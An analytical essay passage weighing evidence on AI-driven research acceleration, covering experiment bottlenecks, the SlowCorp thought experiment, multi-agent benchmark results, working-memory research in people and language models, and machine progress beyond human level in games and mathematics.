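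O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI research already works like this. A faster team can write and debug code in hours instead of days, but testing the ideas still takes time on large computers. O'Shei cites a METR evaluation in which overall progress at Anthropic doubled in a year, although staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. Under Amdahl's law, those numbers would follow if 45% of the work could not speed up. This is weak evidence, because the staff's estimates are rough and progress also depends on how many chips a company has.

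The calculation assumes that faster researchers would run the same experiments as before, but they probably wouldn't. During the 30 days of waiting, researchers who think 100 times faster would have the equivalent of 3,000 days to think. They could use that time to get more out of old results, find mistakes in an experiment before running it, or work out which test would be most informative.

If ten times as much thinking let them get the same answers from a third of the experiments, the project would take 17 days, seven of thinking and ten of waiting, and research would be 5.9 times faster. If they needed only a tenth of the experiments, the project would take ten days and research would be ten times faster. Doing some of the thinking while experiments run would increase both speedups.

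The share of time that today's researchers spend waiting for experiments does not set a fixed limit on how much researchers would gain from thinking faster. Researchers now run as many experiments as they do partly because their own time is scarce, and they would choose differently if thinking took almost no time. But extra thought can't replace every experiment. A project that has to end with a ten-day training run will take at least ten days. The gain from faster thinking depends heavily on how far thought can replace experiments in AI research, which the evidence so far doesn't show.

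### Companies with slower staff

In 2025 Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approached the problem from the other direction. Before asking what much faster researchers would achieve, they ask how badly an AI company would do with much slower ones. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
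|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability of staff | Nobody above the median at a leading AI company | The usual mix | All world-class |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is like a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI takes over its research. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work at 50 times human speed.

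Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. Having slower, fewer and weaker staff would therefore cut progress by at least a factor of ten. They argue that having faster, more numerous and better staff should speed up progress by at least a similar factor, and their best guess for AutomatedCorp is about 20 times. Anyone who expects automation to make little difference has to explain why SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp, or why extra speed stops helping at the speed humans happen to work.

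To show how odd that coincidence would be, they imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are no better than our median. The aliens could run the same thought experiment, with their own companies as NormalCorp, and conclude that faster thinking would hardly help. The aliens would be wrong, because human researchers would be their AutomatedCorp, and we could be making the same mistake. Chalmers similarly argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence.

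A 20-fold gain is still smaller than the 50-fold increase in staff speed, even though AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as many staff, and better ones. By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold increase in speed gives a 20-fold gain if waiting takes up 3% of the time. If waiting takes up 30%, speed alone gives a 3.2-fold gain, so better choices of experiments and better staff would have to provide another factor of six.

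Only part of the 50-fold speed comes from faster thinking. A factor of three comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models. The AI researchers would therefore think at most about 17 times faster than a person. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine 2 million chips running either 200,000 researchers at the full 50-fold speed or 10 million at human speed, so a company might trade speed for copies.

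They discuss several reasons why slowing a company down might hurt more than speeding it up would help. People need time to get started on a task, so 50 separate weeks of work achieve less than a continuous year. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to make up for this. Fitting training runs into a week would also be difficult, but they ask readers to ignore that problem. A cleaner version would give SlowCorp a full year and slow its staff so that the year felt like a week to them.

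Adding people also helps less as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while increasing AutomatedCorp's 50-fold, and they treat each change as worth a factor of about three. The best researchers may also matter more than typical ones. SlowCorp loses its best people, but AutomatedCorp gains nobody better than NormalCorp's best.

A more serious objection is that research needs labour and computing in balance. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would produce far less, but 100 times the usual water would not produce 100 times as much wheat. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this effect is large, because the computing used in AI research grew by a factor of more than ten million between 2012 and 2025 without progress stalling. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if progress depends on experiments near the size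 of the largest current models, a lab can use ten million times more computing and still run only a few of them.

SlowCorp is also at an unfair disadvantage, because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. If researchers had always been slow, they would have developed methods that needed less of their time. SlowCorp would then still be slower than NormalCorp, but probably by less than a factor of ten.

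The comparison shows that people who expect faster researchers to make little difference need a reason. The figure of 20 is an educated guess, and the waiting calculation shows how the true figure could be lower. If 20 is about right, Greenblatt and Lifland expect at least three years' worth of AI progress in the first year after automation.

### Measured returns to time and copies

Chess gives some idea of how much extra thinking time helps. To illustrate the steady Elo gains that Felten described, suppose that each doubling of thinking time adds 50 points. A player who thinks 100 times faster gets 6.6 doublings, or about 330 points, which is enough to score 87% against their former self. A club player rated 1,600 would reach about 1,930, but the best human players are rated above 2,800. Going from 1,600 to 2,800 through thinking time alone would take 24 doublings, a factor of about 17 million.

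AI agents working on open-ended problems can plateau even sooner. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. A score of 1 would mean no wasted space. The best of 60 independent runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached about 0.82 in the first hour and 0.883 after three hours. Given 72 hours, the best of 12 runs reached only 0.891.

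The 1.6 doublings from one hour to three each added about 0.04, and the 4.6 doublings from three hours to 72 each added less than 0.002. The comparison is imperfect because the longer test had fewer runs, and so fewer chances of a lucky one. But the extra hours also gave the agents more time for experiments, so they did not face the bottleneck that would limit a mind that only thought faster.

Three copies of the same model that shared their results got past the plateau, reaching 0.945 in three hours and beating the previous record of 0.894. One agent suggested placing each tile where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to benefit. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first one's message and made it fast enough to be useful. A third then gave extra credit for touching the edges of the box.

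In a different test, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. When four copies worked independently, their best program was 3,160 bytes. The best team of four copies wrote one of 1,957 bytes, smaller than the best known human solution of 2,461 bytes.

Park and colleagues made their most detailed comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. They ran Sonnet 4.6 alone 64 times on each of 25 games. Their results for individual games imply the following returns to independent copies:

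| Independent copies | Games that at least one copy solves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 8 | 3.3% |
| 16 | 5.3% |
| 32 | 8.0% |
| 64 | 12% |

The first few times the number of copies doubles, the success rate nearly doubles too, while later doublings raise it by about half. The figures for large numbers of copies are uncertain, because two of the games had only one success each in 64 attempts. Copies on their own solved three of the 25 games, so any further gain would have to come from a game that all 64 attempts failed.

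Teams of agents that shared their findings did much better than independent copies. Three agents solved 4.6% of games, about as many as 13 independent copies, and five solved 8.0%, about as many as 33. The teams also solved one game that no agent had solved alone, succeeding in 65% of trials. They used roughly twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the same number of independent copies, but independent copies would have needed four to five times as many tokens as the teams to match their results.

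The same study comes close to directly testing Chiang's locked room. On two games, Park and colleagues gave one agent five times the usual number of actions, matching the total for a team of five, but it still did much worse than the team. On one game, the team solved the final level in 15% of trials, five independent copies in about 8%, and the single agent in none. On the other, the team solved 65%, while the single agent never got above 10% at any level.

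This evidence has limits. The researchers picked those two games because teams did well on them, and taking more actions is not the same as thinking faster about each one. Five teammates sharing one agent's normal budget did worse than the single agent. On a set of programming tasks without a reliable measure of partial progress, two agents who communicated did no better than two who didn't. Teams seem to need enough time for each member to explore and a clear way to tell whether an idea has worked.

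### Naam's case against agent swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that even a very large number of agents would not add up to a superintelligence. He accepts that copies can solve many problems faster, but finds that they help far less with harder problems, where the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks that models predicting an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found, and that the difference becomes enormous at a billion agents. He therefore finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's AI models repeatedly making the hardest breakthroughs, though he would like more data and expects to revise his view.

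In an earlier essay, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Naam estimated that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In one of his examples, OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many AI tokens each, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This fits a bottleneck in running experiments, but it doesn't show whether the researchers chose better experiments.

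The results from Park and colleagues, published a month before Naam's essay on swarms, are the best experimental reply to it. Independent copies did show the falling returns he describes, but agents that shared their progress solved a game that no copy had solved alone. The advantage of communicating was also larger with five agents than with three. But five agents are far fewer than a million, and Park and colleagues also say that returns may diminish in larger teams.

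*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about a hundred years of work for one agent, the same as in Chiang's locked room, and it produced a breakthrough. However, the agents were far better at mathematics than an average programmer is at AI research, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The result also can't show how much the number of agents mattered, because there was no comparison with fewer agents working for longer.

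Naam's argument is about copies of today's models, whereas recursive self-improvement replaces the models. The copies don't have to amount to a superintelligence if their work produces a better model, and better models can bring much larger gains than extra copies. On the official score for ARC-AGI-3, which also rewards using few moves, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8% alone, and the best member of a five-agent team averaged 13.6%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for a single newer model. The tests used different games and different software around the models, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Naam would answer that each better model is also harder to find than the last, so the strength of the feedback between models matters more than the number of agents.

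## Experiments on larger working memory

The second change in jsalvatier's comment is a working memory 100 times larger. Nobody can enlarge a person's working memory that much, but psychologists have measured its capacity, used distracting tasks to occupy part of it, and tried to increase it through training. AI developers have built systems that take in far more text at once than a person can remember.

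### How much people can hold in mind

The oldest test is digit span, in which an experimenter reads out a string of digits, usually one per second, and the person repeats them. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit for tests of this kind at about seven items, though he was more interested in how people get around it by grouping. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are hard to remember as 12 separate items, but easy for someone who sees FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Psychologists call each group a chunk, meaning a set of items with strong links to one another and weak links to everything else.

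To measure capacity in chunks, researchers have to stop people from forming larger ones during the test. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed many ways of doing this. Some experimenters show a large array of items too briefly for anyone to rehearse them. Others make people repeat a single word aloud while they memorise a list, or look for the number of items at which performance suddenly gets worse. These different methods give similar averages of three to five chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six.

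*Modelling Working Memory Capacity* says the definition and measurement of the limit are still debated, and some psychologists think the real constraint is time or interference. But BPS's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, a report on a November 2024 meeting, still gives the estimate of three to five items.

A hundredfold increase would therefore mean about 400 chunks. The amount of information they hold depends on what each chunk contains. According to research that Cowan cites, expert chess players hold about as many chunks as weaker players, but their chunks are larger, so an expert can remember a big pattern of pieces as one item. People can thus learn to hold much more in mind within a subject they know well, while the limit on the number of chunks stays the same.

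### Capacity and reasoning ability

People with larger working memories tend to reason better, and the correlation is stronger when the memory test also requires some thinking. In one such test, people read a series of sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. Conway, Getz and colleagues report in *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence* that scores on this test had a correlation of 0.59 with scores on the verbal part of an American university entrance test, compared with 0.35 for recalling a plain list of words.

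Most of this research concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge. Three meta-analyses give different estimates of its correlation with working memory. One found an average of 0.48 across 86 samples. Kane, Hambrick and Conway found 0.72 in 14 data sets where researchers had combined several tests of each ability, which reduces the noise in individual scores. Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed the 86 samples with different methods and got 0.85. Depending on the estimate, the two abilities share 23%, 52% or 72% of their variation. Even the lowest correlation is well above the 0.276 that Cox and colleagues found between brain volume and general intelligence.

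However, these correlations don't show what would happen if someone's capacity grew. Some studies used arithmetic problems to test both abilities, so people who were good at arithmetic did well on both. Motivated people may also try harder on every test, and people who reason well may find better ways to memorise. Individual capacities range only from two to six chunks, so the data include no one with a capacity close to 400 chunks.

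There is also reason to doubt that storage is the important part of working memory. Conway and colleagues mention patients who could repeat only two digits because of brain damage but functioned fairly normally on a wide range of complex tasks.

In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) tested whether working memory affects reasoning by reducing how much of it people had available. They gave 60 students a reasoning test in which each problem is a three-by-three pattern with a missing piece, while a metronome ticked once per second. One group had to say a random digit at every tick, which takes constant attention. Another counted from one to four repeatedly, a third pressed four keys in order, and a fourth ignored the metronome. Saying random digits lowered reasoning scores, but counting and pressing keys did not.

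The researchers then repeated the experiment with 60 students who took three memory tests instead. The table gives the share of variation in scores that the distracting tasks explained.

| Test | All four groups compared | Random digits compared with the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 13% | 15% |
| Shifting letters along the alphabet | 36% | 30% |
| Remembering the answers to sums | 48% | 23% |
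| Remembering the angles of rotated letters | 32% | 17% |

Hagemann and colleagues contrast 15% for reasoning with about 40% for the memory tests, and conclude that fluid intelligence is much more than working memory. But the 15% comes from the second column, and the 40% is roughly the average of the first. The effect of random digits alone is 15% for reasoning and 17% to 30% for the memory tests, which is a much smaller gap. The gap in the first column is wider partly because counting and pressing keys also disrupted two of the memory tests.

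The experiment is still good evidence that people reason worse when something else occupies their working memory. It is weaker evidence about storage, because producing random digits also takes attention and time. It also doesn't show that extra capacity would help as much as lost capacity hurts, just as extra water would help Greenblatt and Lifland's wheat farm less than a drought would hurt it.

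### Attempts to enlarge working memory by training

A more direct test is to enlarge people's working memory and see whether they reason better. Most trials use the n-back task, in which people follow a series of items and indicate whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. A harder version runs two series at once, and the program adjusts the difficulty to the person's performance.

In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that 8 to 19 days of this training, at about 25 minutes a day, improved scores on a reasoning test, and that more sessions led to larger gains. The comparison groups had no training, so some of the gain could have come from people expecting to improve.

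Hagemann and colleagues describe two later trials with better controls, neither of which replicated the result. In the first, people became 44% better at the n-back task over 20 days, but improved no more than the control groups at reasoning or at a different memory test. In the second, the control group practised finding objects in pictures. The people who trained on the n-back task improved greatly at it, but their scores fell slightly on six of eight reasoning measures.

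*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Compared with people who did some other activity, those who trained their working memory gained about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones, and about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. On tests of reasoning, language, reading and arithmetic, the average gain was below 0.1, which would be less than 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

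The meta-analysis did find a statistically significant gain of 0.10 standard deviations in adults' nonverbal reasoning, and of 0.15 for n-back training. *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a report on a randomised trial that also found no transfer, explains why even these gains are doubtful. The five largest effects all came from groups of fewer than 20 people who took a single reasoning test. In four of the five, the control group got worse for no clear reason, and its decline was larger than the trained group's improvement.

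Two studies of narrower questions had similar results. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* tested reasoning by analogy, where the researchers had a specific reason to expect a benefit. People's working memory improved, but their analogies did not. Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017), in *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory*, studied 69 children aged eight to ten, whose mental abilities were still developing. The 42 who trained for ten sessions improved on tests of working memory but not on tests of intelligence.

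These findings are strong evidence against training as a way to make people cleverer, but only weak evidence against jsalvatier's argument, because the change in working memory was so small. Individuals range from two to six chunks, so a standard deviation of about one chunk is plausible. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would then be about a third of a chunk, while the argument is about adding nearly 400 chunks.

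If the correlation of 0.72 were entirely due to working memory improving reasoning, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in capacity would raise reasoning by about 0.22 standard deviations, or three IQ points. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to detect that reliably, so any one small trial could easily miss it. But the meta-analysis, which pooled many trials, found less than half the predicted gain. Either capacity has a weaker effect on reasoning than the correlation suggests, or the training taught people better ways to do memory tests without enlarging their working memory.

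### Why the store is small

If human working memory is small for reasons specific to brains, a machine could have a larger one and benefit from it. But a larger one could be useless or harmful, as the commenter NZ claimed on Econlib, if a small one is better for thinking.

Some neuroscientists attribute the limit to brain rhythms. In their account, the brain keeps each item active in its own cycle of a fast rhythm, at 40 cycles per second, and repeats the whole set on each cycle of a slower rhythm, at 10 per second, which leaves room for four items. But Cowan notes that researchers first used this theory to explain a limit of seven, which requires the slower rhythm to run at 5.7 cycles per second, so the theory can fit either number. A limit of this kind would not apply to a computer, whichever number is right.

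Interference is harder to escape. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports experiments in which people remembered lists of words and then had to identify one of them. They made more mistakes on longer lists, but the wrong word they chose was nearly always another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which belonged where. Oberauer concludes that the limit is on bindings, the temporary links between each item and its place or role.

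Reasoning also seems to depend on such links. In *Which working memory functions predict intelligence?*, Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008) found that the ability to relate several items to one another predicted reasoning at least as well as the ability to store and process them. If that is right, extra room for separate items would help little if the mind kept confusing them. Larger sets also contain far more possible links, with six pairs among four items but 79,800 among 400.

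Cowan also discusses several possible advantages of a small store:

- **Faster search.** Someone who has to check every item in an unorganised list of eight makes eight checks. If the list is in two groups of four, the person can check two groups and then four items, which makes six. The psychologist James MacGregor calculated that grouping starts to save effort once there are more than four items, or about six if the search stops when it finds the target.
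- **Noticing weak patterns.** Small samples tend to exaggerate correlations. If two features of the world have a correlation of 0.7, the correlation that someone is most likely to see in four examples is close to 1. In experiments by Yaakov Kareev and colleagues, people with smaller working memories were more likely to notice moderate correlations.
- **Easier learning.** Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network on sentences with a complex structure. It learned more easily when its memory started small and grew than when its memory was at full size from the beginning.

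None of these is a good reason for a machine to keep a small store. The first is an argument for organising the contents, because grouping makes a large store easier to search. With four items or groups at each level, five levels can hold 1,024 items, and checking everything at each level takes only 20 steps. The second advantage has a drawback, because small samples also produce patterns that aren't there. If two features are unrelated and normally distributed, four examples will still show a correlation stronger than 0.7, in either direction, 30% of the time. A mind with a large memory could look at four examples for a quick impression and 400 when it needed to be right. Elman's network ended up with a large memory, so that result is a reason to start with a small memory but not to keep it small.

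### How language models cope with more information

The context windows of today's language models hold several books. If a chunk is about one sentence, 400 chunks is only about 20 pages. By that measure, language models passed the hundredfold mark long ago.

But fitting information into the window doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a task borrowed from psychology. They gave language models a stream of updates that repeatedly changed the values of categories such as "visual art" or "tools", then asked for the latest value in every category. This is like asking for a patient's most recent blood pressure from a log that also contains all the earlier readings.

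Each of the 46 categories received between 3 and 400 updates, shuffled together with those of the other categories. At 400 updates per category, a model had to give the current value of all 46 categories from a stream of 18,400 entries. The instructions named the categories to report both before and after the stream.

Accuracy fell by a similar amount each time the number of updates doubled. The medium-sized models had perfect scores at 3 updates, but all except one dropped to zero by 400. That is about seven doublings, so those models lost about 14 percentage points per doubling on average. The largest models declined more slowly and were still relatively accurate at the end. When models were wrong, they usually gave an earlier value from the right category.

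More updates also make the text longer, so length could have caused the decline. Wang and Sun therefore kept the length constant in another version, and accuracy still fell as the number of competing values rose. Models with more parameters, the numbers set by training, tended to resist interference better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. Telling models to ignore the earlier values barely helped, although similar instructions do help people.

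When the updates arrived in strict sequence instead of shuffled together, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain amount of interference and then suddenly collapsed. Larger models within the same family had a higher threshold.

Like the people in Oberauer's experiments, the models picked items that had appeared but linked them to the wrong place. Human accuracy in tests of this type tends to level off as interference builds up, whereas the accuracy of most models kept falling. Wang and Sun suggest that people can actively break outdated links and that language models can't. Their experiments measured only the models' answers, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Every model in the study is also at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may have much higher thresholds.

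### Whether a context window is working memory

The human comparison depends on whether the person can look at the text. A patient person with a printed copy of the stream could find all 46 current values, however many updates there were. From memory alone, a person could not keep track of 46 unrelated values, because human working memory holds only about four chunks. The medium and large models got all 46 right when there were few updates. They therefore did much better than a person working from memory, but were less reliable than a person who could look back at the page.

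If a context window counts as working memory, because everything in it is available to the model while it works, then language models already have the hundredfold increase that jsalvatier proposed. A model that reached human level would need to improve in some other way. Earlier models had long context windows and were still worse than people at many tasks, which would also suggest that a huge working memory does not by itself make a mind superhuman at everything.

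A proponent can reply that the models' other weaknesses hid the benefit. Someone with a perfect memory and poor judgment may achieve little, but the same memory would help them a lot if their judgment improved. On this view, the benefit of large windows could grow as models improve in other ways. Wang and Sun's results are consistent with this, because larger models made better use of the same text.

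If working memory means the number of links a system can keep distinct while it thinks, then a long context window is more like a set of written notes, and the models' real capacity is much smaller than the length of their windows. Developers would still have a hundredfold increase to make, which supports the claim that human-level software has room to improve. But the increase would be harder than jsalvatier implied, because developers could not get it by lengthening the window. They would need larger models, different training or a new design. That weakens premise 4, which holds that some of the shortfall is easy to remove.

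A short computer program could do Wang and Sun's task perfectly by keeping a table with 46 rows and overwriting a row whenever a new value arrived, so a language model that can write and run programs doesn't need to remember 18,400 entries. This works because the task specifies in advance what to keep track of. In research, people often find out only later which of a thousand observations mattered, and a table that keeps only the latest values would have lost the others. Herbert Caron's point about finding the one pertinent item also applies to external memory.

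### Whether people already have the same advantage

People can use external memory too. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, made this point in March 2026 in posts quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet expects machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he argues that people can get most of this from "externalized cognitive tools". He also argues that intelligence itself has an upper bound and that clever people are already approaching it.

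Chollet is right that tools can overcome the limit on what people hold in mind. Cowan mentions an experiment in which people learned to store some of the digits on their fingers and so exceeded their normal memory span. With pen and paper, most people can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which almost nobody can do in their head. AI researchers already work with notes, databases and computers, so the relevant question for recursive self-improvement is how much a larger working memory would add to these tools.

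A larger working memory could still add a lot, because people get information back from their tools slowly. Zheng and Meister give reading speeds of 28 to 45 letters per second, so reading 400 notes of 100 letters each takes about 15 to 24 minutes. By the end, a reader would have only a few in mind. Comparing every pair of notes at one second per pair would take 22 hours. A mind that could hold all 400 at once without confusing them might notice a connection immediately.

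A computer can make those comparisons in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to tell it what kind of connection to look for. Tools therefore replace working memory well when people know what they want to calculate, but poorly when they are still working out the question. People also need less working memory than this arithmetic suggests. Conway and colleagues point out that complex thought needs quick access to more than four items, and that people get it by rapidly retrieving information from long-term memory. An expert who knows the 400 notes well wouldn't have to reread them all.

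Smith replies to Chollet that some patterns may be too spread out for people to handle even with tools. He calls them "cloud laws", regularities that are useful but too complex for anyone to grasp intuitively or explain. A group of people can't easily divide up such a pattern, because each person has to understand a part and put it into words for the others. An AI could work with the whole pattern in its working memory. Smith suggests that economics, politics and the behaviour of turbulent air might contain such patterns.

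Smith's main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress, and then language models learned to write fluently. But this example doesn't fit the argument very well. Children learn to speak with a smaller working memory than an adult's, so people clearly can master the patterns of language, even if they can't explain them. Language models learned these patterns through training, which gradually adjusted billions of parameters over many separate pieces of text, not by processing vast amounts of text at once. The parameters are closer to long-term memory, and enlarging that is a different change from the one jsalvatier proposed.

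Smith's example of the German company Zeiss is better. Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how to make them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among many employees, who aren't always aware of them. Smith imagines that factories could record everything their workers do, and that an AI could connect thousands of small actions with the quality of the results. A notebook helps least with this kind of problem, because no one could hold all those records in mind or know beforehand which actions matter.

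Even so, the example is a prediction about what AI could do, and Smith agreed in a reply to a reader on Noahpinion that the whole post was speculative. An AI might also solve the problem by analysing the recordings in small batches and storing what it learned, much as language models learned to write. The example would support the case for a larger working memory only if the AI found patterns with all the recordings in view that it missed when it analysed them a few at a time.

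## Machines that have passed human level

Machines have already caught up with the best people in some skills, so we can look at what happened next. If something about intelligence itself stops improvement near human level, progress in these skills should have slowed as machines reached that level. Progress should have continued past it if premise 2 is right and nothing ties the stopping point to human level.

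### What sceptics predict

Chollet expects a slowdown because of how he defines intelligence. In the posts about external tools, which Smith quotes in Asia Times, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more work makes hardly any difference. Chollet thinks clever people are close to the bound but have not reached it.

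Towell explains in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet, that the ratio describes how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge that works in new situations. Suppose someone estimates how often a coin lands heads from 100 tosses. If the true figure is about half, the best possible estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points, while a learner who wastes half the tosses will be off by about seven. Only more tosses can reduce the typical error below five points, and with 10,000 it falls to half a point. Chollet's bound therefore limits what a mind can learn from a given amount of experience, but not what it can learn in total.

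Towell accepts that a bound exists, but argues that people are close to it only on problems like those our ancestors faced. He relies partly on a theorem that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is weak support, because most possible problems have no pattern at all, and few real problems are like that. His example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence, because biologists had already worked on that problem for decades with the help of supercomputers.

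In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt. They think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far surpass people, as it has at chess. In many others, they argue, chance causes an "irreducible error" that no forecaster or planner can avoid, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their claim concerns particular tasks, and they accept that AI capabilities in general are likely to increase indefinitely.

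The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argues that more intelligence eventually stops helping when physical resources are fixed. An infinitely clever baseball player would still miss some balls, because muscles can move only so fast. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording applies this to the whole economy. Better software can optimise a production line, but the factory still needs machines, and new medicines still need trials on patients.

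Kording's limit depends on the available equipment, so it could lie far above human level or below it. One of his readers pointed out that a lack of intelligence may be what mainly limits robots, in which case smarter AI would raise the physical limit too. Of these sceptics, only Chollet and, for certain tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect progress to slow near human level.

### Chess, Go and draughts

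The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to cross the human range in several skills, starting with chess in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

| Skill | Range the machines crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
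| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

These times depend on how much money and computing power people put into each problem. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by a question from AI Impacts, adds that researchers tested some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to say when those programs passed beginners or average players. Because the list also leaves out every skill at which machines are still worse than people, it can show whether machines stop improving at human level, but not whether they will reach that level in everything.

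Chess programs kept improving after they passed human level. AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 Elo points and the highest rating any human has achieved at 2,882. Machines crossed that range at an average of about 42 points per year. The strongest programs are now rated above 3,500 on rating lists for chess programs, roughly 650 points above the human record.

The Elo formula turns a lead of D points into an expected score:

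1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a lead of 650 points, the program would score about 98 points on average in a 100-game match, and the person would score about two, perhaps from four draws. The same gap separates the human record holder from a strong amateur rated 2,232. The comparison between program and person is approximate, because the programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

AI Impacts counted 11 years from superhuman play to the best performance known in 2020, so machines must have passed the top human players by 2009. They have gained 650 points in the 17 or more years since then, or at most 38 per year, which is a little slower than before. The slowdown may come partly from the choice of scale and partly from chess itself. The strongest programs draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced ones. Chess may well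 have a ceiling that these programs are approaching, but if so, it is far above the level of the best human players.

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). DeepMind trained the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and beat that program 100 games to none. Learning from people can hold a machine near human level, but self-play gave AlphaGo Zero another source of experience.

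A program that is, on average, far better than people can still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs. He used a tactic that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for flaws.

Draughts is the example that best supports Chollet. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, AI Impacts treats this proof as the end of progress, since a player who makes no mistakes can draw with any program. By that measure, programs could improve very little on Tinsley, although AI Impacts notes that they could still get better at beating players who make mistakes.

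*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* considers whether computers beat Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, because they are very good at chess or because people are bad at it. A comparison with draughts suggests that the complexity of the game matters. The best human players came close to perfect play in draughts, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but not in chess, which has more than 10^40.

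### Two mathematical results from 2026

Mathematics has no Elo rating, but it has open problems, which nobody has yet solved. The forecaster Robert de Neufville thought in 2025 that language models were not particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this is "clearly no longer the case", because the models now solve important open problems in mathematics.

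One of those problems was the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. It concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and a second polynomial map undoes it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v). The first map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point, is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

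By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false for three or more variables. To check a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant to confirm that it is constant, and then confirms that two different inputs give the same output. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to turn one output back into two inputs.

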